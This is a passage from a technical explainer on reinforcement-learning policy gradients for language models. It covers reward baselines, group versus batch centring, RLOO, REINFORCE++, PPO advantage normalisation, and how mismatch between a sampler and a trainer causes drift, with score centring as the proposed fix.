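Every failure proved so far is for the natural gradient. With the ordinary softmax gradient, a policy can't keep sampling only one answer forever, even without a baseline. *Small steps no more* (2025), also by Mei and co-authors, proves this by contradiction. Suppose that from some point on the policy samples only answer $a$. The probabilities of the other answers must then have a finite sum over time, since otherwise the policy would sample one of them again. But each update raises the logit of $a$ only in proportion to those probabilities, so the total rise is also finite. Because all logits stay finite, every answer's probability stays above some fixed positive value, and the policy must sample the others infinitely often.

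This keeps the policy from stopping at one answer, and further steps in the proof show that it reaches the best one. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, had proved convergence with probability one for a small constant step size, assuming no two answers have the same mean reward. *Small steps no more* extends the result to any constant step size.

However, the guarantee applies only over an unlimited number of updates. Suppose two answers have rewards of 10 and 11 and start out equally likely. With no baseline and a step size of 1, sampling the worse answer once moves the log-odds by 10 towards it and leaves the better answer with a probability of about 0.00005. Each further sample of the worse answer lowers that probability slightly. The policy will sample the better answer again with probability one, but the median wait is about a billion updates.

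A smaller step prevents this, at a price that depends on the offset. The proof by Mei and colleagues uses a step size of

$$\eta = \frac{\Delta^2}{40\,K^{3/2}\,R_{\max}^3},$$

where $K$ is the number of answers, $\Delta$ the smallest difference between their mean rewards and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible magnitude of a reward. Changing the rewards from 0, 1 and 2 to 10, 11 and 12 raises $R_{\max}$ from 2 to 12 and makes this step 216 times smaller. The bound on the shortfall in reward after $t$ updates has the form $C/t$, and the same change multiplies $C$ by at least 216 if everything else in it stays the same. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual cost may be much lower. Subtracting a baseline improves them by reducing the range of the advantages.

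$C$ is also larger when the best answer's lowest probability during training is smaller. Mei and colleagues prove that for some problems the policy makes almost no progress for a period inversely proportional to the best answer's starting probability. This is partly due to the softmax rather than sampling, since a policy trained with exact gradients can also stay on such a plateau for a very long time.

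The simulations in *Small steps no more* show the same limitation. They use four arms with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, no baseline, and ten runs of a million updates at each step size. All runs converged quickly at step sizes of 1 and 10. At 100, one run in ten was still far from the best arm at the end, and at 1,000, three were. The other runs at these two sizes often came closer to the optimum than those with small steps, so a larger step can improve the final policy but also risks leaving it far from the best arm. The paper acknowledges that its theorem does not show how the step size affects convergence.

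Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025) answered part of that question in *Does stochastic gradient really succeed for bandits?* They measured regret, the total reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. For two arms, they found a sharp step-size threshold that scales with the difference between the arms' mean rewards. Regret always grows logarithmically with time below this threshold, but above it, regret can grow as a power of time on some problems, which is much faster. Arms with similar mean rewards therefore need small steps, even where convergence in the limit is certain.

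### When a baseline helps and when it does not

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) has the classic demonstration of how an offset affects the ordinary gradient. They drew the true mean rewards of ten arms from a normal distribution centred on +4 and ran the gradient bandit algorithm with and without a baseline, which was the running average of past rewards. The version with the baseline chose the best arm more often at both step sizes they tried. Raising the rewards to be centred on +4 did not affect that version, because the running average adjusted to the new level.

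Mei and colleagues got the opposite result with the same kind of baseline. They also used ten arms, but with mean rewards between 0 and 1, and they started the best arm at a probability of only 0.03 or 0.02. The policy took longer to find the best arm with the running average than without a baseline. At first it mostly chose a mediocre arm, so the average settled near that arm's reward. When the policy finally sampled the best arm, the advantage was only the small difference between that arm's reward and the average, whereas without a baseline the update used the whole reward. Committal behaviour therefore also reinforces good answers on the rare occasions when the policy samples them.

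The two experiments are compatible. When rewards are near +4, most of the noise comes from the offset, which a baseline removes. Mei and colleagues' rewards had little offset, and no baseline of this kind could reduce their noise, which had a standard deviation of 1.

Chung and colleagues found that a low baseline can also keep the ordinary gradient from reaching the best arm within the length of an experiment. They used the bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, a uniform starting policy and a step size of 0.5. Some of 40 runs with the lower baseline had not reached the best arm by the end of training, while all runs with the other baselines had. When the policy started with 49% probability on each of the two worse arms, a few runs with the minimum-variance baseline also failed to reach the best arm by the end of training.

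### From bandits to language models

Language model training stops after a limited number of updates, so a proof that the policy will eventually find the best answer gives little assurance. Whether the policy recovers in time from reinforcing a bad answer early on depends on the step size, the reward offset and the initial probability of the good answers.

The proofs also assume that each answer has its own logit, which is not true of a language model. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends convergence at any constant step size to logits that are linear functions of given features, under conditions on the features and rewards, but a neural network departs much further from the original assumption. Language-model training also usually uses Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate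 of its recent size. This could undo some of the protective shrinkage of the ordinary gradient when the policy is nearly certain. However, the estimate reflects gradients from all prompts, so one prompt on which the policy is certain would still contribute little.

Results from sequential decision problems are mixed. Chung and colleagues trained policies to cross a grid of four rooms, with the most valuable goal in the furthest room. With the natural gradient, low baselines made the policy commit early and often left it stuck, in one case without reaching any goal. With the ordinary gradient, baselines at equal distances above and below $b^*$ gave similar results. When they scaled those distances to the size of the advantages, the policy with the higher baseline stayed more varied, as expected, but earned less reward.

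Language-model training also differs from these bandits in ways that weaken the feedback loop. An update typically averages over many responses, which reduces the drift, and PPO and GRPO clip the update once a batch has moved the policy far enough. A prompt may appear only a few times in a run, whereas a bandit repeats the same choice at every update. The loop has more chances to affect habits that recur across prompts, such as a way of opening an answer or laying out a solution, because every batch samples them again.

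The balance between drift and progress applies more easily to other settings than the theorems about permanent failure do. If rewards lie around a level $c$ and two equally likely habits differ by $\Delta$ in average reward, progress overtakes drift after roughly $4(c/\Delta)^2$ independent samples. For a checker that gives 1 or 0, with an average reward around 0.5 and a difference of 0.1 between the habits, that number is in the low hundreds, allowing for noise in the rewards. For a reward model whose outputs lie around 10, the same difference would take about 40,000 samples without a baseline.

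## Which responses should the mean be taken over?

Subtracting a mean removes the shared sign only across the full set of responses used to compute it. Suppose a batch contains two responses to an easy prompt, with rewards of 9 and 10, and two responses to a hard prompt, with rewards of 1 and 2. Subtracting the batch mean of 5.5 gives the easy prompt's responses advantages of 3.5 and 4.5, and the hard prompt's responses −4.5 and −3.5. The four advantages sum to zero, but the two for each prompt still share a sign. The update therefore pushes towards even the worse response to the easy prompt and away from even the better response to the hard one.

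Subtracting each group's own mean, 9.5 or 1.5, gives advantages of −0.5 and 0.5 for both prompts. The update then compares each response only with the other response to the same prompt. This is the comparison that matters, because the policy determines the responses but not the prompts.

For each prompt, the two sets of advantages differ by the group mean minus the batch mean, which is +4 for the easy prompt and −4 for the hard one. Batch centring therefore has the same effect as centring by group and then adding this constant as a reward.

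### Same average, different noise

On-policy, a constant reward has zero expected gradient, so both means give the same expected gradient up to a constant factor, derived below. But the batch mean makes the gradient noisier. To measure the extra noise, suppose each prompt has only these two answers, both equally likely, and the policy samples one. The table shows how far the log-odds of the better answer move, in units of the step size, if the subtracted mean is treated as fixed.

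| Subtracted | Easy prompt: better / worse answer sampled | Hard prompt: better / worse answer sampled | Average | Standard deviation (easy, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +10 / −9 | +2 / −1 | +0.5 | 9.5, 1.5 |
| Batch mean, 5.5 | +4.5 / −3.5 | −3.5 / +4.5 | +0.5 | 4, 4 |
| Prompt's own mean | +0.5 / +0.5 | +0.5 / +0.5 | +0.5 | 0, 0 |

The batch mean reduces the noise on the easy prompt but increases it on the hard prompt, whose rewards were already close to zero. With the batch mean, the standard error takes 64 samples of a prompt to fall to the size of the average change.

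The problem is milder when an automatic checker gives rewards of 1 or 0. The batch mean then lies between the two, so a right answer never gets a negative advantage and a wrong one never gets a positive advantage. But if all eight answers in a group are right, they still all get positive advantages, whereas subtracting the group mean would give them advantages of zero.

Some noise remains in the gradient whichever mean is subtracted. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, split the variance of the gradient into parts and showed that a baseline affects only the part due to the choice of action. A baseline does not reduce the variance due to the situations the agent encounters, including the prompts in the batch in language-model training.

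### Leaving out the response itself

Unlike a group or batch mean, the leave-one-out mean for a response excludes that response's own reward. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses this mean within each group.

The two are closely related. Let $b_i$ be the mean of the other $n-1$ rewards in a set of $n$. The full mean is $\mu = \frac{1}{n}\big(r_i + (n-1)\,b_i\big)$, and therefore

$$r_i - \mu = \frac{n-1}{n}\,(r_i - b_i).$$

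*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves this for a group, where $n = G$. In the example, the leave-one-out advantages for the easy prompt are −1 and 1, and group centring gives half of each. Since the policy samples responses independently, $b_i$ does not depend on response $i$ and is a valid baseline. Group centring therefore gives the correct expected gradient multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, which a larger learning rate can offset.

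The same algebra applies to a batch of $N$ responses, with a factor of $(N-1)/N$. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for batch centring and scaling with several rewards. If the batch statistics are held fixed, the expected update follows the gradient of a weighted sum of the average rewards. Those statistics depend on the sampled responses, which adds an effect of order $1/N$.

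With $n = 1$ the factor is zero, because the mean of a single reward is that reward. A batch of one response therefore produces no update, however good or bad the response was, and the leave-one-out mean is undefined. Group centring fails in the same way when the policy samples only one response per prompt, so the baseline then has to come from other prompts, earlier updates or a value function.

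A running mean averages rewards from earlier updates. If the code updates it only after computing the advantage, it is a valid baseline and works even with a single response. But a running mean over all prompts has the same weakness as the batch mean, since 5.5 is still wrong for both the easy and the hard prompt. It also lags, so when the policy improves quickly, it stays below current rewards and most advantages become positive. A separate running mean for each prompt solves the first problem, but a prompt may come up only a few times in a training run, so its mean comes from an earlier policy by the time it is used again.

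### When the batch mean is less noisy

The table above is too favourable to the prompt's own mean because it uses the exact value, which training can only estimate from a few responses. *Shrinking the Variance* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares the errors of two estimates. A leave-one-out group mean is correct on average, but its error has variance $v = \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]/(G-1)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of rewards within a prompt. The batch mean varies less but is wrong for any prompt that is easier or harder than average, and its typical squared error is roughly $s$, the variance of the prompts' true means.

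The batch mean is the better estimate when $v$ exceeds $s$. For a checker that gives 1 or 0, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]$ is 1/6 and $s$ is 1/12, so the two errors are equal at three responses per prompt. The batch mean is more accurate with two responses, and the group mean is more accurate with four or more.

Zeng and colleagues propose a mixture, which they call a shrinkage baseline. It gives weight $1-\lambda$ to the leave-one-out group mean and weight $\lambda$ to the mean of the other prompts. The best weight for a batch of $n$ prompts is

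$$\lambda = \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{v}{v+s}.$$

With evenly spread success rates and many prompts, $\lambda$ is about 0.4 for four responses per prompt and 0.12 for sixteen. In the easy-and-hard example it is below 0.01, because rewards vary much more between prompts than between responses to the same prompt. The mixture keeps the gradient unbiased because both means and the estimate of $\lambda$ exclude the reward of the response being evaluated. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) derives a similar mixture, which also relies more on other prompts when groups are small or prompts are alike.

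Zeng and colleagues tested several baselines by training a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with 64 questions per update and five random seeds. The group-based means did best with eight responses per question, and the batch-based means did relatively better with two, as the error analysis predicts. The mixture had the highest accuracy at every group size, with 55.2% for two responses, 57.3% for four and 58.9% for eight. Every other baseline was within about two percentage points of it, so the choice of mean mattered less on this task than the number of responses. In their larger mathematics experiments with four responses per question, the mixture achieved a relative improvement of 2.3% to 5.5% over RLOO. The mixture also reduced the gradient's variance by 11% to 67% across the four training runs where they measured it.

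### The value function and PPO's second subtraction

PPO's value function needs only one response per prompt. If its predictions were exact, it would predict 9.5 at the start of a response to the easy prompt and 1.5 for the hard one, and advantages would average zero on every prompt. Poor predictions can leave a non-zero mean. Tucker and colleagues re-examined a paper that had credited a more elaborate baseline with reducing variance by up to six orders of magnitude. They traced the result to a poorly fitted value function, which had left advantages with a non-zero mean. An ordinary baseline removed about as much variance.

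They also warn against fitting the value function to a batch before using it to compute that batch's advantages. Doing so biases the gradient, and a sufficiently flexible network could memorise the rewards and reduce every advantage to zero. Subtracting the batch mean has the same effect when the batch contains only one response, because the mean equals that response's reward.

Many PPO implementations then subtract a second mean, taken over all the advantages in the batch, and divide by their standard deviation. If the value function is too low by the same amount for every prompt, the subtraction corrects the error. But it can change the sign of an individual advantage. Suppose three responses have advantages of 0.1, 0.8 and −0.3. Their mean is 0.2, and subtracting it turns the first advantage into −0.1. If the value function was 0.2 too low for every prompt, −0.1 is the correct value. If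 it was accurate for the first prompt and too low only for the second, the update makes a response less likely even though it was better than expected.

When the mean is taken over whole responses, the leave-one-out identity still applies, so such reversals add noise without changing the direction of the expected gradient. PPO code usually takes the mean over tokens, which gives long responses more weight. In the simplest setting, the advantage at token $t$ is the final reward minus the prediction $V_t$. If the batch contains only one response, subtracting the mean over its tokens leaves $\bar V - V_t$, where $\bar V$ is the average prediction. The reward cancels, so the update no longer depends on whether the response was good.

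Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, object to the second subtraction because it can turn small positive advantages negative, which could hamper exploration. They removed batch-wide normalisation from a PPO-style recipe and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Without normalisation, training reward was about the same, and accuracy on AIME 2025, which was not in the training set, was higher. But they removed the subtraction and the division together, and much of their explanation concerns the division, which enlarges small leftover errors once the policy has nearly mastered its training set. The experiment therefore does not show whether sign reversals do any harm.

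*Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026) raises the same concern for robot policies. It rescales positive and negative advantages separately so that their average magnitudes match, instead of subtracting a shared mean. This preserves every sign, but the advantages no longer sum to zero. In a batch with nine positive advantages and one negative, the total stays strongly positive, so some of the committal behaviour that centring would have removed remains.

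Older results on batch-wide normalisation outside language models are mixed. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) found that it helped on some simulated control tasks and hurt on others. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found it harmful for navigation, despite its near-universal use.

### REINFORCE++

*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for batch statistics in language-model training. It proposes two algorithms, neither of which uses a value function. The first, plain REINFORCE++, subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, then centres and scales the result over the whole batch, typically 1,024 responses or more. It works with a single response per prompt, so the batch can include more prompts.

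The second, REINFORCE++ with baseline, samples a group of responses for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward, and then centres and scales over the batch. The rewards in each group already sum to zero after the first step, so centring them again changes nothing. In effect, this version subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation of the centred rewards across the batch.

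Hu and colleagues make three arguments against group statistics. First, they prove that GRPO's advantage is biased. They write each reward for a prompt as the prompt's true mean plus independent normal noise $\epsilon_i$, and show that the expected advantage, given $\epsilon_i$, is not $\epsilon_i$. Subtracting the group mean multiplies $\epsilon_i$ by $(G-1)/G$ on average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then multiplies it by a factor that depends on $\epsilon_i$, because an extreme reward also raises the standard deviation.

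Because the first factor is a constant, only the division by the group's standard deviation causes a real distortion. Bay and Yearick also identify this division as the only step that changes the objective. The proof is therefore not evidence against the group mean or RLOO. Hu and colleagues include RLOO in their criticism, although their own formula for it has no division.

A large batch doesn't make the batch mean a good estimate for each prompt either. Hu and colleagues point out that batch statistics converge to constants as the batch grows, but the batch mean converges to the average over all prompts, which is 5.5 in the example.

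Their second argument is that a small group may have a standard deviation close to zero, which makes the advantages explode. This again concerns dividing by the standard deviation, and even with that division no advantage in a group of eight can exceed about 2.6. Their third argument is that group methods encourage overfitting because they teach the policy to beat its other responses to the same prompt rather than to earn a high reward overall. However, if the mean is subtracted without dividing, the expected update still points along the gradient of the average reward, so any such effect would have to come from the division or from noise.

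The experiments compare the algorithms as complete packages. The table gives the main results, with the plain version in every row except the last.

| Test | REINFORCE++ | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat benchmark (one response per prompt against four) | 46.7 | 46.8 |
| 30 AIME 2024 questions used for training | 71.0 | 95.0 |
| AIME 2025 after that training, one attempt | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 after that training, 16 attempts | 40.0 | 0.4 |
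| Logic puzzles, average | 62.1 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2024 after training on MATH, eight attempts | 21.0 | 19.0 |
| AMC 2023 after training on MATH, eight attempts | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| MATH-500 after training on MATH, one attempt | 72.0 | 73.0 |
| Mathematics with Python tools, average of five benchmarks (version with baseline) | 24.1 | 22.6 |

In the chat experiment, REINFORCE++ matched GRPO with a quarter as many responses per prompt, which is useful when computing power is limited. The GRPO model also moved further from the reference model during training, which Hu and colleagues interpret as exploitation of the reward model. But the two algorithms apply the KL penalty differently, so the choice of mean may not be the reason.

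The largest gap comes from training on just 30 questions, where GRPO fitted the training set much more closely, so the comparison does not show how REINFORCE++ would generalise at the same training accuracy. In the last row, both algorithms subtract the group mean, so the choice of mean cannot explain the difference. AIME 2025 alone accounts for about 70% of the gain in that row. None of these experiments changes only the mean.

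Hu and colleagues themselves recommend the group mean for harder tasks. When a model calls tools over several turns, many groups contain no useful response, and subtracting the group mean stabilises training by filtering them out. They also report that plain REINFORCE++ works best with rewards of −1 and 1, while the version with a baseline works equally well with 0 and 1. The preference is odd because centring and scaling over the batch turn both pairs of rewards into the same advantages. The main difference is that plain REINFORCE++ subtracts the KL penalty before normalising. Doubling the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers halves the penalty's relative weight, which could explain the preference.

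A small experiment by Olaleye and colleagues weakly favours group statistics. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with two rewards and 32 responses per batch. A control that normalised each reward over the batch earned less training reward than a method that normalised within groups. The control was run with only three seeds, and it changed both the mean and the standard deviation. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, compared normalisation over minibatches, normalisation over groups and no normalisation. It found no significant difference in evaluation results or in how response length grew.

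### What open-source trainers do

Swift's *REINFORCE++*, a documentation page for an open-source training library, lists group normalisation as the default for its GRPO trainer. Users can switch to batch-level normalisation or turn normalisation off. The option named `reinforce_plus_plus` implements the version with baseline, which subtracts the group mean, so it uses a different mean from the plain algorithm.

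Two batch-level options in this library also scale advantages differently. With the default estimator, the batch setting divides group-centred rewards by the standard deviation of the raw rewards, which is 4.03 in the easy-and-hard example. The `reinforce_plus_plus` estimator divides them by the standard deviation of the centred rewards, which is 0.5. The first gives advantages of ±0.12 and the second ±1. The raw standard deviation is larger because it includes the difference in difficulty between prompts.

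The PPO recipe that Qi and colleagues took from verl, another open-source library, in June 2026 included batch-wide normalisation, which they removed. Older PPO code can also scale rewards without centring them. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) describes a function from OpenAI's 2019 code that subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and optionally adds the original mean back. With that option, rewards of 9 and 10 become 8.5 and 10.5, which are further apart but still positive. This is acceptable in PPO because the value function is used to subtract the shared level afterwards, but in a method without a baseline, the same normalisation would leave the rewards all with the same sign.

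## Why does a constant reward move the policy when another copy of the model generates the samples?

When training is on-policy, a constant added to every reward adds only noise to the gradient. In practice, the copy of the model that generates the responses (the sampler) and the copy that computes the gradients (the trainer) often assign different probabilities to the next token. The expected gradient of the trainer's log-probability over the sampled responses is then no longer zero, so a constant reward moves the policy in a consistent direction. Averaging over more samples does not remove this drift.

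### Why the two copies differ

The sampler and the trainer are supposed to hold the same parameters, but they usually run different software because the sampler produces one token at a time while the trainer processes a whole response in parallel. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) describes several reasons why their outputs differ. In the worst case, the two programs have different bugs or use different number formats. For instance, the sampler may be quantised, meaning that it stores numbers with fewer bits than the trainer to save memory and time.

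Correct programs that use the same number format can still give different results, because computers round after each addition, which makes the order of additions matter. In one 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2, since the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down to 2. The sampler and the trainer process arrays of different shapes, so they often add the same numbers in different orders. Engineers can write code that keeps the order the same, but this takes a lot of work and uses the hardware less efficiently.

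Stale weights can also make the sampler's policy differ from the trainer's. To keep all processors busy, many training systems let the sampler continue generating while the trainer updates its parameters. Some responses in a batch, or the first part of a single response, then come from an older policy. The delay is longest in tasks such as programming with tools, where attempts may take anywhere from minutes to days.

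### Drift and signal

Marek and Ryabinin split the expected update at a single position in a response into two parts. Given the text so far, let $p_v$ and $q_v$ be the probabilities that the trainer and the sampler assign to token $v$. Let $s_v = \nabla_\theta \log p_v$ be the token's score and $R$ the reward or advantage of the whole response. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, so

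$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\,s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar s}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}_q(R,\, s)}_{\text{signal}}, \qquad \bar s = \sum_v q_v\, s_v.$$

The signal depends on which tokens lead to higher rewards, while the drift depends on the rewards only through their mean. On-policy, $\bar s$ is zero, so the drift is zero too.

For a softmax, the score of token $v$ with respect to the logits is $e_v - p$, so the expected score is simply $q - p$. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the sampler gives them 0.7 and 0.3, and every reward is 1. Sampling the first token changes the logits by (0.4, −0.4) times the step size, and sampling the second changes them by (−0.6, 0.6). The average is

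$$0.7 \times (0.4, -0.4) + 0.3 \times (-0.6, 0.6) = (0.1, -0.1).$$

A constant reward of 10 gives ten times this change, and subtracting the constant before the update gives zero change. The table shows the expected change in the first token's logit. It also includes cases in which the second token's reward is higher by 1, where the change should be negative.

| Rewards (first, second token) | Drift | Signal | Total |
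|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10, 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1 | 0.03 | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| 10, 11 | 1.03 | −0.21 | 0.82 |
| −0.3, 0.7 (10.3 subtracted) | 0 | −0.21 | −0.21 |

With rewards of 10 and 11, the average update raises the logit of the worse token, as it does in this example whenever the offset exceeds 1.8. On-policy, a baseline reduces noise without changing the average update. Here, subtracting the sampler's mean reward of 10.3 also corrects the direction of the average update. The result still differs slightly from the on-policy value of −0.24 because the sampler's probabilities determine how often each token appears.

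### Imitating a copy of itself

The drift has the same form as distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities. The student minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_v q_v \log p_v$, and the direction that reduces this loss fastest is $\bar s$. Drift therefore moves the trainer towards the sampler when the mean reward is positive and away from it when the mean reward is negative.

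Imitating a fixed sampler is harmless because the drift eventually stops. In the example, the trainer's probabilities would approach 0.7 and 0.3, where $q - p$ is zero. But in online training, the code regularly copies the trainer's new parameters to the sampler, and the sampler's errors then apply to those parameters too.

Suppose the sampler's rounding always adds about 0.44 to the log-odds of the first token, enough to raise its probability from 0.6 to 0.7. When the trainer's probability reaches 0.70, the refreshed sampler's is 0.78. When the trainer reaches 0.78, the sampler is at 0.85, and when the trainer reaches 0.85, the sampler is at 0.90. The policy approaches certainty although both tokens earn the same reward. Real rounding errors are less regular, but Marek and Ryabinin argue that the same feedback loop makes training collapse.

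By contrast, if the sampler is only stale, meaning it matches an earlier version of the trainer, the formula implies that a positive mean reward pulls the trainer back towards that version and a negative mean reward pushes it further away.

### Offline and online training

To test whether refreshing the sampler's weights matters, Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They added a small error to the sampler's weights. The sampler stayed fixed in the offline runs and kept receiving the trainer's new weights in the online runs. They compared three reward schemes: 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and rewards centred within each group. On-policy, all three would give the same expected gradient, apart from the factor of $(G-1)/G$ for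 centring.

Offline, only the scheme with 1 and 0 was stable, and it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the right answers. The other two schemes were unstable because they include negative values, and nothing limits how far the trainer can lower the probability of a response that a fixed sampler keeps producing. Online, the scheme with 1 and 0 was the least stable and group centring was the most stable.

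The drift formula predicts the online result, since centring brings the mean reward closer to zero. It may also explain why rewards of 1 and 0 did worse than rewards of 0 and −1. At 70% accuracy, for example, the mean rewards are 0.7 and −0.3, so the drift is more than twice as large under the first scheme. However, centring also reduces noise, so this comparison cannot show that drift caused the instability. A better test removes the drift without changing the rewards.

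### Importance sampling

The usual remedy for mismatch is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the ratio $p_v/q_v$. In the two-token example, the ratios are 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33. The average change under a constant reward becomes 0.7 × 0.86 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.33 × 0.6 = 0, so the drift disappears.

Importance weighting increases variance, because the ratio can be very large for a token to which the sampler assigns very low probability. Practical methods therefore limit the ratio. Truncated importance sampling caps it, and masked importance sampling drops any token whose ratio falls outside a set range. Marek and Ryabinin's experiments used a cap of 2 and a range of 0.5 to 5.

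Both restrictions can bring back some of the drift. Suppose the trainer gives two tokens 0.96 and 0.04, and the sampler gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Without correction, a constant reward of 1 raises the first token's logit by 0.03 on average. The second token's ratio is 4, and capping it at 2 leaves an average rise of about 0.019, nearly two-thirds of the original drift.

Correcting each token with only its own ratio leaves another mismatch, because the sampler also determines how often the trainer sees each partial response. The full correction multiplies the ratios of all tokens up to the current one. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (Siboni, 2026) shows that for text generation this product corrects the frequency of each partial response exactly, but its variance grows exponentially with length.

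Siboni measured the trade-off on sequences of six tokens with a vocabulary of four, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. When the two policies were far apart, the full correction had no bias, but its mean squared error was about ten times that of PPO's single-token ratio. The PPO update, however, had a cosine of only 0.20 with the true gradient. Raising the product of the earlier ratios to the power 0.25 gave a lower error than PPO and a cosine of 0.53. Unrestricted single-token ratios already cancel the drift from a constant reward, because they make the expected score zero after every partial response, so the product of earlier ratios is needed only to correct the signal.

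### Score centring

Marek and Ryabinin propose a method that removes the drift without ratios. Score centring subtracts the expected score under the sampler from each token's score, so the update becomes

$$R\,(s_v - \bar s).$$

For the logits, the centred score is $s_v - \bar s = (e_v - p) - (q - p) = e_v - q$, so score centring replaces the trainer's probabilities with the sampler's in the softmax rule. In the two-token example, sampling the first token now changes the logits by (0.3, −0.3) and sampling the second changes them by (−0.7, 0.7). These changes average to zero at the sampler's frequencies of 0.7 and 0.3. With rewards of 10 and 11, the average change in the first logit is −0.21, which comes only from the difference between the rewards.

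Unlike a baseline, which changes the reward, score centring subtracts a vector from the score. On-policy, that vector is zero, so score centring does nothing. Off-policy, a baseline can also remove the drift, but only if it equals the expected reward at the current position in the response, which would require an exact value function. A group mean is a single number for the whole response, so group centring leaves some drift wherever the expected reward has already risen or fallen.

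Score centring does not replace a baseline either. With a constant reward of 10, score centring makes the average update zero, but sampling the first token still changes the logits by (3, −3), and sampling the second changes them by (−7, 7). The random drift described in earlier sections therefore remains unless the training code also centres the rewards.

Computing $\bar s$ exactly requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each, storing these probabilities would take about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer's distribution, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This matched the exact calculation in all their tests, as did storing 32 tokens. Storing 128 added less than 1% to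 the running time.

### How well the corrections work

In their main experiments, Marek and Ryabinin used REINFORCE with group-centred rewards for every method, with eight responses per prompt and one optimiser step per batch. The methods differed only in how they corrected the mismatch, so any benefit of score centring is in addition to that of group centring.

The first experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown with a fixed random error added to the sampler's weights, using three seeds per method. Larger errors made training collapse earlier. Truncated importance sampling was stable at the smallest of three error levels but collapsed after about 180 steps at the middle level and 40 at the largest. At the largest level, training was stable only with score centring, alone or combined with truncated or masked importance sampling.

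With more realistic mismatches, the best method depended on the cause of the mismatch. When the sampler was quantised to 8-bit integers, score centring did best, with or without the ratios. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, score centring did better with the ratios than alone. Score centring measures the signal at the sampler's frequencies, which are badly out of date by then, and the ratios partly correct for this. PPO's clipping handled stale weights, but training collapsed under quantisation because the clipping limits suit the probability changes that training produces, not numerical errors.

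The largest experiment trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics problems at three levels of quantisation. With an 8-bit floating-point sampler, even the uncorrected method was stable and reached 58% accuracy on the training problems. When the sampler's cache (its saved intermediate results for earlier tokens) was also stored in 4-bit floating point, the uncorrected method collapsed within 200 steps, while score centring reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. With an 8-bit integer sampler and a 4-bit integer cache, score centring reached 30%, truncated importance sampling 12%, and every other method less than 5%.

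These results support the claim that drift causes the collapse, because score centring removes little else. They do not show that ordinary training needs score centring. Marek and Ryabinin made the mismatch severe on purpose because they had struggled to find natural settings where the best methods differed measurably in short runs. Responses were limited to 512 tokens for the small model and 1,024 for the large one. At the mildest level of quantisation, correction made no clear difference.

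They argue that mild mismatch does the same damage over longer runs, but they did not test this. They cite conflicting reports. One group found 8-bit sampling stable with token-level ratios, while a Microsoft team saw runs diverge despite its efforts to minimise the mismatch. The comparison at the harshest level of the 30-billion-parameter experiment rests on four seeds for score centring, three for each of the truncated and masked methods, and one for the rest. The competing methods also used default settings not tuned for such severe quantisation.

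### Random rewards and clipping

Clipping can also move the policy even when rewards carry no information about quality. The best-known evidence comes from random rewards, which give each response a 1 or a 0 with equal probability. After group centring, the expected advantage of every response is zero, so the mismatch between sampler and trainer produces no drift. The expected advantage stays at zero after dividing by the group's standard deviation, because every response is equally likely to receive each of the group's advantages.

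Random rewards should therefore not change performance on average. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them with GRPO raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Lambert, a co-author, gave smaller gains in an early account on Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, with 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones.

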